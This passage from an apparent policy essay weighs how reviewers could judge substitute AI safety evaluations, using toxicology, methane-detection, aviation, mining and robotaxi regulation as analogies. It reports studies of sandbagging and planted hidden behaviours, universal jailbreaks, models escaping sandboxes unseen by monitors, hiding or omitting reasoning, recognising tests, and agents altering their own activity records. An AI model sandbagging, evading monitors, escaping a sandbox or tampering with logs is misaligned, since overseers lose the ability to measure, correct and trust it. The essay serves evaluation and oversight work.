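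The threefold cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary. Among the 105 chemicals for which the panel could vary it, a twofold cut-off gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 59%, while a fourfold cut-off gave 78% and 93%. A developer could likewise improve its suite's specificity, but miss more dangerous models, by raising the score at which it calls a model dangerous. The reviewer therefore has to set both the cut-off and the margin before the trial.

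### When the old test is wrong

The mouse test later became the standard for judging newer tests that use no animals, so its own errors began to matter. Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023), in *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, compared it with carefully checked human data on 56 chemicals. The test detected 44 of 47 human allergens, a sensitivity of 94%, but cleared only two of nine harmless chemicals, a specificity of 22%. With only nine chemicals, the specificity figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 60%. In a larger and less strictly checked set, the test cleared 11 of 28 harmless chemicals.

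The problem was worst for chemicals that dissolve easily in fat. Of the 11 that tested positive in mice, five were harmless to people, compared with two of 40 among the rest. Natsch and colleagues suggest that high doses of these chemicals irritate the skin and make cells multiply without any allergy. Where several animal-free tests had seemed to miss allergens in this group, some of their negative results were probably correct. *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* reports that, judged against human data, combinations of animal-free methods predicted skin allergy with 76–85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the mouse test.

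The same thing could happen to a good AI suite. Imagine 20 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. The experts detect 16 of the dangerous models and raise no false alarms, while the suite gets all 40 right. A reviewer who treats the experts' verdicts as the truth will count 24 models as harmless, including four that the suite correctly called dangerous. The suite then appears to have a specificity of 83% (20 of 24).

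### Methane detectors and a known leak

In some industries, testers can set the true value themselves instead of inferring it. At METEC, a test site run by Colorado State University, staff open valves on oil and gas equipment and meter how much methane escapes. In a single-blind trial, the company operating the detector doesn't know when or where the gas is leaking, or how fast. Periods without a leak show how often the detector raises a false alarm.

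Researchers usually report the result as a curve, because a detector that finds nearly every large leak may miss most small ones. They often summarize the curve by the leak rate at which the detector succeeds 90% of the time. The EPA uses this measure in its rules on new detection technology, under which operators with less sensitive detectors generally have to search more often.

AI models also vary in how dangerous they are, so a single sensitivity figure can mislead. The suite might detect 95% of models that can carry out a complete attack on a network unaided, but only 40% of those that need a few hints. If safeguards should begin with models that need hints, the relevant sensitivity is 40%.

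Running a weak test suite more often won't necessarily make up for its gaps, though. A suite with no questions about a particular skill will miss that skill every night, whereas a leak that one survey misses may be easier to see the next day, when the wind has changed.

### How many reference cases are enough

A suite that detects ten out of ten dangerous models has an observed sensitivity of 100%, but a considerably worse suite could have done this by luck. If the true sensitivity is *p*, the chance of *n* hits in a row is *p*ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that the result supports with 95% confidence:

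lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Hits | Sensitivity supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 30 out of 30 | 90% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | 99% |

These are the best possible results for each number of cases. One miss in 30 lowers the bound from 90% to 85%, and one miss in 20 gives a bound of only 78%.

Comparing two methods takes even more cases. Suppose the experts detect 16 of 20 dangerous models and the suite detects 15. Both detect the same 11 models, and the suite finds four that the experts miss. The suite's measured sensitivity is only five percentage points lower than the experts', but under a rough one-sided 95% bound (the difference minus 1.645 standard errors), its true sensitivity could be about 30 points lower. The reviewer could not accept the suite as equivalent on this evidence.

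Expert testing makes a large trial expensive. Testing 59 dangerous models for 20 days each would take 1,180 working days, plus the time to test harmless ones. The reviewer could run the suite on all the cases and have the experts test a random sample of them. This would give a good estimate of what the suite detects and a rougher estimate of what the experts detect. It might be more practical to set a minimum sensitivity for the suite than to try to prove that it matches the experts exactly.

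### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers have begun training models to have a particular flaw or to hide a particular ability. These models can serve as reference cases, since the researchers know what an evaluation should find and the evaluators don't.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that hide what they can do. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

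A blue team had 160 person-hours to study five models without knowing which were sandbagging. It classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three harmless models, for a sensitivity of one in two and a specificity of zero in three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of five right, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

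When the researchers trained the models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so improvement did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. That may not matter much for a capability evaluation, because the reviewer needs to know what the model can do more than why it scored low earlier.

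Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted a success if any guess was right.

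The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool raised overall success from 35.5% to 58.0%, but no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

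A developer could therefore get a reassuring figure by choosing an easy planting method. It could also make its sample look larger than it is by counting repeat runs as separate cases. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, which shows how consistent it is but adds no new flaws for it to find. There were only 14 behaviours, and a perfect record on 14 independent cases would support a claim that the detection rate is at least 81%, but no higher.

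To use planted cases for the overnight suite, the reviewer would have an outside evaluator prepare them in secret, using several planting methods and strengths, and mix in harmless models that behave oddly. Hiding an ability a model already has is safer than teaching it a new one. The OECD guidance advises against excessively hazardous reference chemicals, and likewise nobody should train a model to help with biological weapons just to check a test. Evaluators could hide a harmless laboratory skill instead, but the reviewer would then have to assume that a suite that finds this skill would also find the dangerous one.

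### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Natural flaws may differ from planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, and that a flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might be more widely spread and harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may reveal its abilities more easily than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

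But some planted cases may be harder to detect than any that evaluators will meet in practice. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself that it should fail a test might do so in writing that an evaluator could read.

Since nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is most realistic, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds. A reviewer can do this and give failures more weight than successes, because a suite that misses easy planted flaws is unlikely to find subtle natural ones. Finding the easy flaws doesn't show that the suite would find subtle ones. But a miss on an exceptionally well-hidden flaw shouldn't disqualify the suite, especially if the experts miss it too.

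Natural reference cases would help to settle the matter. Developers keep old models, and some of these turned out after release to have skills or faults that testers had missed. The reviewer could run the suite on the original versions of these models and compare the results with those from planted cases. There are few such models, and developers may already have adjusted their suites to catch the well-known failures, so the less publicised ones would make a better test.

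## How well common AI evaluation substitutes match what they replace

Developers are likely to offer five substitutes in particular, because these save time or avoid outside scrutiny. A developer could use a question set instead of a trial with people, or automated attacks instead of human experts. It could rely on its own staff instead of outside evaluators, monitor a model after release instead of testing it beforehand, or read the model's written reasoning instead of testing its behaviour. The best evidence is on question sets, and it gives little reason to think they match trials with people well.

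### Question sets in place of trials with people

Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether a model helps beginners do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The direct test is a randomised trial. One group of beginners gets the model, another gets only the internet, and the difference in their results is the model's *uplift*. A biology benchmark takes hours instead of months and needs no laboratory.

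The benchmark results of models were already alarming by mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite a test of virology troubleshooting on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They also gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

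The largest public trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a much less dramatic result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

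The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate isn't on the same scale as the benchmark's 4.16, which compares correct answers rather than completed laboratory tasks. But a reviewer who used the benchmark figure to forecast laboratory success would have expected far too much.

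The benchmarks also failed to predict where models would help. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, but in the laboratory the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for cloning. They helped more with growing cells, which depends on manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports frequent wrong advice in the participants' conversations with the models, so the beginners' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give better advice.

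The benchmarks erred on the side of caution, since a developer relying on them would have treated its 2025 model as more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggested. A low benchmark score could therefore reasonably replace a trial, as long as the questions cover the tasks that matter and the testers tried hard to draw out what the model knows.

It is riskier to accept a small trial as a reason to ignore a worrying benchmark score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with only 8 and 10 participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another small trial, which compared how much the company's Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledges that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory and that the result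 was not statistically significant. A reviewer could not treat this result as proof that Beam adds no danger.

Benchmarks keep up with new models better than trials do. The laboratory trial took roughly 22,600 participant-hours (153 people averaging 37 four-hour sessions each), and its results came out six months after the last session. By September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reported that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus, so the 2025 trial probably understates what newer models can do.

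Some benchmarks are also getting closer to laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a check of one result in a real laboratory, where a robot assembled DNA using a procedure written by a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because charts selected for publication may leave out the ambiguity of real results. If robots do more of the handling, a beginner's clumsiness will matter less and computer-based tests will become a better guide. Until then, a reviewer could accept a benchmark between laboratory trials and require a new trial when models have changed a lot.

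### The effort behind a score

Part of the gap between benchmarks and trials comes from elicitation. Benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked the right questions, which beginners in a trial may not ask. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. A determined attacker with months to practise might get more out of a model than these beginners did.

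Two automated tests can differ in the same way, for example in how many attempts they allow. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared the practices of eight AI developers in 2025. In some hacking tests, OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at a task and counted one success as enough, and the institute found that Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

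1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 95% | Over 99% |

A one-attempt suite and a 12-attempt test agree on a model that can't do the task at all, and nearly agree on one that almost always can. They differ most when a model succeeds only some of the time, as it will when its first dangerous skills appear. A developer could honestly show that the two tests matched on last year's weak model, and the one-attempt suite could still badly understate the danger of this year's model.

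Refusals cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues scored them as zero on one set of tasks, whereas OpenAI counted them as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer should insist that both methods use the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same treatment of refusals, or ask for scores at several levels of effort. For five of the eight developers, the institute found no mention of elicitation methods, so a reviewer couldn't begin this comparison from what those developers had published.

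### Automated attacks in place of expert attackers

The most serious weakness expert red-teamers can find in a model's safeguards is a *universal jailbreak*, a general method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises results from its AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

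These systems could serve as reference cases for an automated attack suite. Experts have already broken all of them, so a suite that reports any of them as secure is wrong. Counting how many of the original versions the suite breaks would measure its sensitivity but not its specificity, since none of these systems is known to be secure.

The 40-fold increase also means that agreement on an old model is weak evidence of agreement on a new one. When a jailbreak took minutes to find, a list of well-known tricks might have done nearly as well as an expert. Developers can train their models to resist those tricks, so the same list may find nothing in a newer system that an expert could still break in an afternoon. The suite's results would then overstate the improvement in safety. An AI agent that adapts its attacks to the model's replies would match an expert more closely, and the reviewer could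 test it on the same systems.

Automation is better at finding rare failures. Suppose a plainly worded request gets past the safeguards once in a thousand attempts. An expert who tries it 50 times has about a 5% chance of seeing it work, while an automated suite that tries it 5,000 times has a chance of over 99%. Developers can also rerun the suite after every small update, which would be too expensive with experts. The reviewer could reasonably accept automated attacks for minor updates and require experts when a developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards.

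### The developer's staff in place of outside evaluators

Developers' own staff often have a better view of a model than outsiders do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of outside access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
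| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to words | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal workings, including further training | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

They suggest that the levels correspond to three standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. With less access, evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. In the sandbagging experiment described in the previous section, further training was the method that restored every sandbagging model's full performance, and evaluators can do it only at AL3.

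Outside evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. For comparison, the Code's 20 business days are about four weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising computing costs are putting further pressure on outside evaluators.

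An internal test with full access and two months of work may well detect more than an outside test with neither. But the staff who run it work for a company that wants to release the model, and they may overlook the same problems as the rest of the company. AISI's jailbreaks are good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses that remain after a developer's own work, because the developers had built the safeguards to prevent jailbreaks. The jailbreaks don't show how much the developers' testing had missed, since a company may know about a weakness and release the model anyway.

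Internal and external testers can also agree. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found their latest models harder to monitor, as AISI did. The companies' findings are more believable because disclosing them was not in either company's commercial interest. A reviewer should be more sceptical when an internal test produces the result the developer wanted.

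Some arrangements are only partly independent because the developer still does an important part of the evaluation. Outside groups chose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind's staff then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. It would probably work better for the developer's staff to run the long tests, since they have the access and computing power, and for outsiders to rerun a sample, add their own tasks and decide what the results mean.

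### Monitoring after release in place of testing before it

A developer in a hurry might propose to test a model lightly, release it and monitor it. Monitoring has the advantage of covering weeks of actual use, which testers can't fully imitate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an example. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its own staff could use the Mythos Preview model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. Long tasks on a network had been hard to test properly in 24 hours.

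The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It prefers gradual release with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. One model is not much evidence for this, and a longer review might have caught some of the behaviour. The monitored use was also internal, so the case supports adding a stage between testing and public release more than it supports skipping the tests.

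Monitoring protects people only if the monitor notices a problem in time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

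The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A well-defended system in normal use should do considerably better. But a developer that wants to replace pre-release testing with monitoring would still have to test its monitor this way before release.

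Developers also need to monitor their models during testing, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

### Written reasoning in place of observed behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Instead of testing how its model behaves in many situations, a developer could offer this text as evidence that the model isn't planning harm or hiding an ability. OpenAI already does something similar. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that the company bases key evidence of GPT-6 Astra's good intentions on monitoring the model's reasoning.

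OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by its specificity. A monitor that catches 80% of bad behaviour and clears 90% of harmless behaviour scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Charnock and colleagues say that reasoning can also help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real inability, which an evaluation score can't do by itself.

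Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on a close connection between what the model writes and what it does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. For example, the monitor has to catch the harm, and it may fail to if it is too weak or colludes with the model.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

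Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their lack of control as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

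Both trends partly result from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their *perplexity* is lower, meaning they predict text better, and that some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

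Developers can make this worse by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good, since the model may then learn to write harmless-looking text. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer should ask every developer that relies on written reasoning whether it graded that reasoning during training.

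This substitution may therefore be acceptable for one model and not for its successor. A developer could report the hardest problems that each new model solves without writing out its reasoning. If a dangerous task is well within that limit, harmless-looking reasoning is little evidence of safety. If the task is far beyond it, the model will probably have to write out some of its reasoning, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns that a monitor may still miss the danger. Reading the reasoning still works in some serious cases. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their reasoning openly revealed it.

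### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

The 96% measures how often the model wrote that it might be in a test, not how often it was deceptive. A model may consider that possibility without concluding that it is being tested, or may reach that conclusion and behave no differently. If later models consider the question without writing about it, the measured rate will fall even if they recognise tests just as often.

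Recognition can make two methods agree on one model and disagree on the next. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary tasks, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share *r* of test runs. The test will then measure a rate of:

m × (1 − r)

If *m* is 20%, a test that the model recognises half the time will measure 10%, and one it recognises 96% of the time will measure 0.8%. Both would measure 20% for a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises them. A developer could show that the two tests agree perfectly on such a model, then use the more recognisable one on a model that does change its behaviour.

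If a model recognises two evaluations as tests equally often, their results will agree even if both are badly wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that either is accurate. The reviewer should compare how often the model recognises each test, as well as the scores, and check both methods against the model's behaviour in monitored internal use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

### The substitutions compared

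The ratings below describe how well the evidence supports a judgement about each substitution, not how good the substitute is.

| Substitution | What it preserves | What it loses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets for trials with people | A measure of what the model knows, which testers can repeat for every new model | Whether people can use the help, and on which tasks | Good for mid-2025 models, though few participants finished the laboratory trial; weak for current models |
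| Automated attacks for expert red-teaming | Coverage of known attacks; better at finding rare failures | New attacks, and hours of adapting to one model | Weak, because AISI's figures cover experts only |
| Internal staff for independent evaluators | Technical depth, often with more access and time | Distance from the developer's interests and blind spots | Moderate on differences in access; weak on how much outsiders add |
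| Monitoring after release for testing before it | Realistic conditions and long tasks | The chance to prevent harm before anyone uses the model | Weak on the benefits, from one model's history; moderate on missed escapes, from simulations |
| Reading written reasoning for testing behaviour | Clues to why a model acted, including signs of pretence | Anything the model works out without writing or leaves out | Good that it has worked and that newer models weaken it; weak on how often it fails in ordinary use |

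## Who must prove equivalence, and how firmly

The evidence for most of these substitutions is weak or moderate, so reviewers will often have to decide while they are still unsure. Suppose the developer of the overnight suite submits a trial in which the suite did about as well as the experts, but on only 12 models. Someone must pay for a larger trial or go without one. The reviewer needs to know how sure to be before accepting the suite, and the developer needs to know which evaluation to use in the meantime. People tend to call all three issues the burden of proof, but a rule can be strict about one and lax about another.

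### Rockets, workplaces and mines

The FAA's rules for licensing rocket launches set a high standard of proof. Under section 450.37, *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), a company must meet each requirement unless it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that another approach is equally safe. In American law, clear and convincing evidence has to make a claim highly probable. An ordinary civil case needs only a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning the claim is more likely true than not.

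Some launch requirements allow no alternatives. These include the main limits on danger to the public, such as the cap of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. A company can propose a different way to calculate the risk, but not a higher cap.

The FAA is less strict about how equal the two approaches must be. Its *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018), which extended the equivalence option to more of its space rules, defined an equivalent level of safety as an "approximately equal" one. So the company must show very convincingly that its approach is roughly as safe. The standard of proof determines how sure the reviewer must be that an alternative stays within the equivalence margin.

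A worried reviewer could tighten either, but the costs differ. In the earlier statistical example, the number of model versions a developer needs for a good chance of passing is roughly:

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) × s / (Δ − g))²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences (5 points), Δ is the margin and *g* is the suite's true shortfall (2 points). The values z₁ and z₂ come from statistical tables and depend on the required confidence and the desired chance of passing. An 80% chance of passing requires about 40 versions with a margin of 4 points and 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to about 65. Cutting the margin to 3 points at 95% confidence increases it to about 155.

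A launch company that can't show equivalence may ask for a waiver, but it must then argue that waiving the requirement is in the public interest and won't jeopardise safety. The FAA expected a wider equivalence option to reduce waivers. If AI reviewers make equivalence too hard to prove, they should expect more developers to ask for exemptions instead, and an exempted developer runs no replacement test.

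US workplace law has a lower standard of proof but a more demanding procedure. Under section 655(d) of title 29 of the US Code, an employer that wants a *variance*, or permission to depart from a safety standard, must show by a preponderance of the evidence that its workers will be as safe as under the standard. The workers receive notice and may take part in a hearing, and the government can inspect the workplace. A lower standard of proof is easier to defend when the people a mistake would harm have had a chance to challenge the evidence. When an AI developer submits confidential test results, there is no such challenge unless the reviewer appoints an independent evaluator to make it.

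Mining law has the strictest test of equivalence. Under section 811(c) of title 30, a mine may use an alternative that will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection" as the standard. (The government can also modify a standard if applying it would make a particular mine less safe.) The words "at all times" rule out averaging, so a ventilation system that is better on most days and worse on a few would fail. The overnight suite would fail too, because it scored a few models far too low even though its average error was acceptable. No AI evaluation could meet a literal guarantee, but a limit on the largest errors would apply the same principle.

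### When the regulator doesn't answer

Under most of these rules, the prescribed requirement stays in force while the regulator decides. An employer must follow the workplace standard until it gets a variance or an interim order, and a rocket company can't launch without a licence.

The EPA's methane rule, as adopted in March 2024, has the opposite default for new leak-detection methods. If the EPA does not decide on a request within 270 days, the method receives conditional approval. The agency announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, so these terms may change. The EPA's rule for hazardous air pollutants, described in the first section, similarly lets a company use its substitute test if the agency has not answered within 45 days.

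Automatic approval stops an agency from blocking a good method by ignoring it. But a missed deadline isn't evidence that the method works, because the reviewer may just have had too few staff. For methane, a bad approval means that some leaks last longer, but the EPA can still withdraw the approval. An AI developer that has published a dangerous model for download can't take it back.

US launch law has a safer way of pressing the agency to decide on time. The FAA has 180 days to decide on a licence application, and if it misses the deadline it must notify Congress, but the applicant still cannot launch. An AI rule could likewise make a late reviewer explain the delay to a minister or a parliament while the developer keeps using the prescribed evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires neither the explanation nor the continued use of the prescribed evaluation, so delay favours the developer.

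### Companies that certify themselves

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet performance standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they don't need approval before they sell a new model. NHTSA investigates when certified vehicles appear not to comply.

Zoox (2022), Amazon's robotaxi company, described the system in a letter to NHTSA. A manufacturer must take reasonable care, but NHTSA doesn't issue approvals. The manufacturer may use tests other than NHTSA's, computer simulation, or engineering analysis. It can therefore replace the government's test without telling anyone that its own method is equivalent. It still needs evidence, but only has to submit it if NHTSA asks.

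This suits ordinary cars fairly well, since the government can buy one and test it. Zoox's vehicle was a harder case.

### Zoox's robotaxi

Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and can drive in either direction. On 30 June 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met every applicable federal standard. The company could have asked for an exemption, as Nuro did for a driverless delivery vehicle that NHTSA exempted from three requirements in 2020. NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle instead.

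Public pictures of the vehicle suggested that it might not comply, and in September 2022 NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain itself. Zoox replied that it had assessed the vehicle against 20 standards using the agency's published procedures, four using those procedures with minor adjustments, and three using its own procedures for applying the controls. It said it had hired many of the same test laboratories that NHTSA uses. Where a standard seemed to require equipment for a human driver, Zoox had considered the requirement's purpose. It cited past cases in which NHTSA had read old standards flexibly, including a 1999 letter accepting a hybrid car's engine-starting system. In that case, though, NHTSA had decided what the standard's purpose allowed, whereas Zoox made that decision itself.

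In March 2023, NHTSA opened a formal investigation to determine how far Zoox's certification depended on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on the company's own conclusions that some standards didn't apply (NHTSA, 2023). Inspectors examined two vehicles, and in December 2024 the agency reported multiple apparent violations. Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback* quotes Zoox as saying that its discussions with NHTSA concerned mirrors, windscreen wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake. Zoox argued that these make sense only for a human driver. That is reasonable as a point about what a mirror is for, but Zoox had certified compliance with the standards as they stood.

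The two sides then settled the matter without agreeing on it. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) asked for permission to run a demonstration service. The company maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, and it expected to keep them on public roads while NHTSA considered the request. NHTSA (2025) agreed on 4 August, with 28 conditions. Zoox couldn't keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency, and it had to report crashes within one business day. It also had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards. On the same day, NHTSA closed its investigation, which had grown from one vehicle to 64.

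Later that month Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, and this time it had to justify the exemption before receiving it. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the company had to show that the standards were preventing it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. The exemption also had to be in the public interest. NHTSA asked Zoox further questions and received 120 public comments. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the standards assume a human driver and don't define safety objectively. TTD, a federation of transport unions, urged the agency to refuse the application and first write national rules for driverless vehicles.

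NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. NHTSA can change the operating conditions and order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Within days of the exemption, Zoox announced that it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

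Legally this is an exemption, since Zoox doesn't have to meet the eight standards in full, but NHTSA could grant it on this ground only by finding equivalent safety. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that no performance requirements exist for the software that replaces the driver, and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA could ask whether the robotaxi stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for how well the software drives, so its finding couldn't cover that. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year project to help create the first such standards. Someone reviewing an AI developer's claim of equivalence would face the same gap if the prescribed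 evaluation left out a danger.

Companies often prefer self-certification because it is faster. Zoox did get onto the road sooner by self-certifying, but NHTSA took two and a half years to report what was wrong, compared with 11 months to decide on the commercial application. This comparison makes prior approval look somewhat better than it is, because the agency had already studied the vehicle for three years and had political backing to approve it.

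### Tesla's Cybercab

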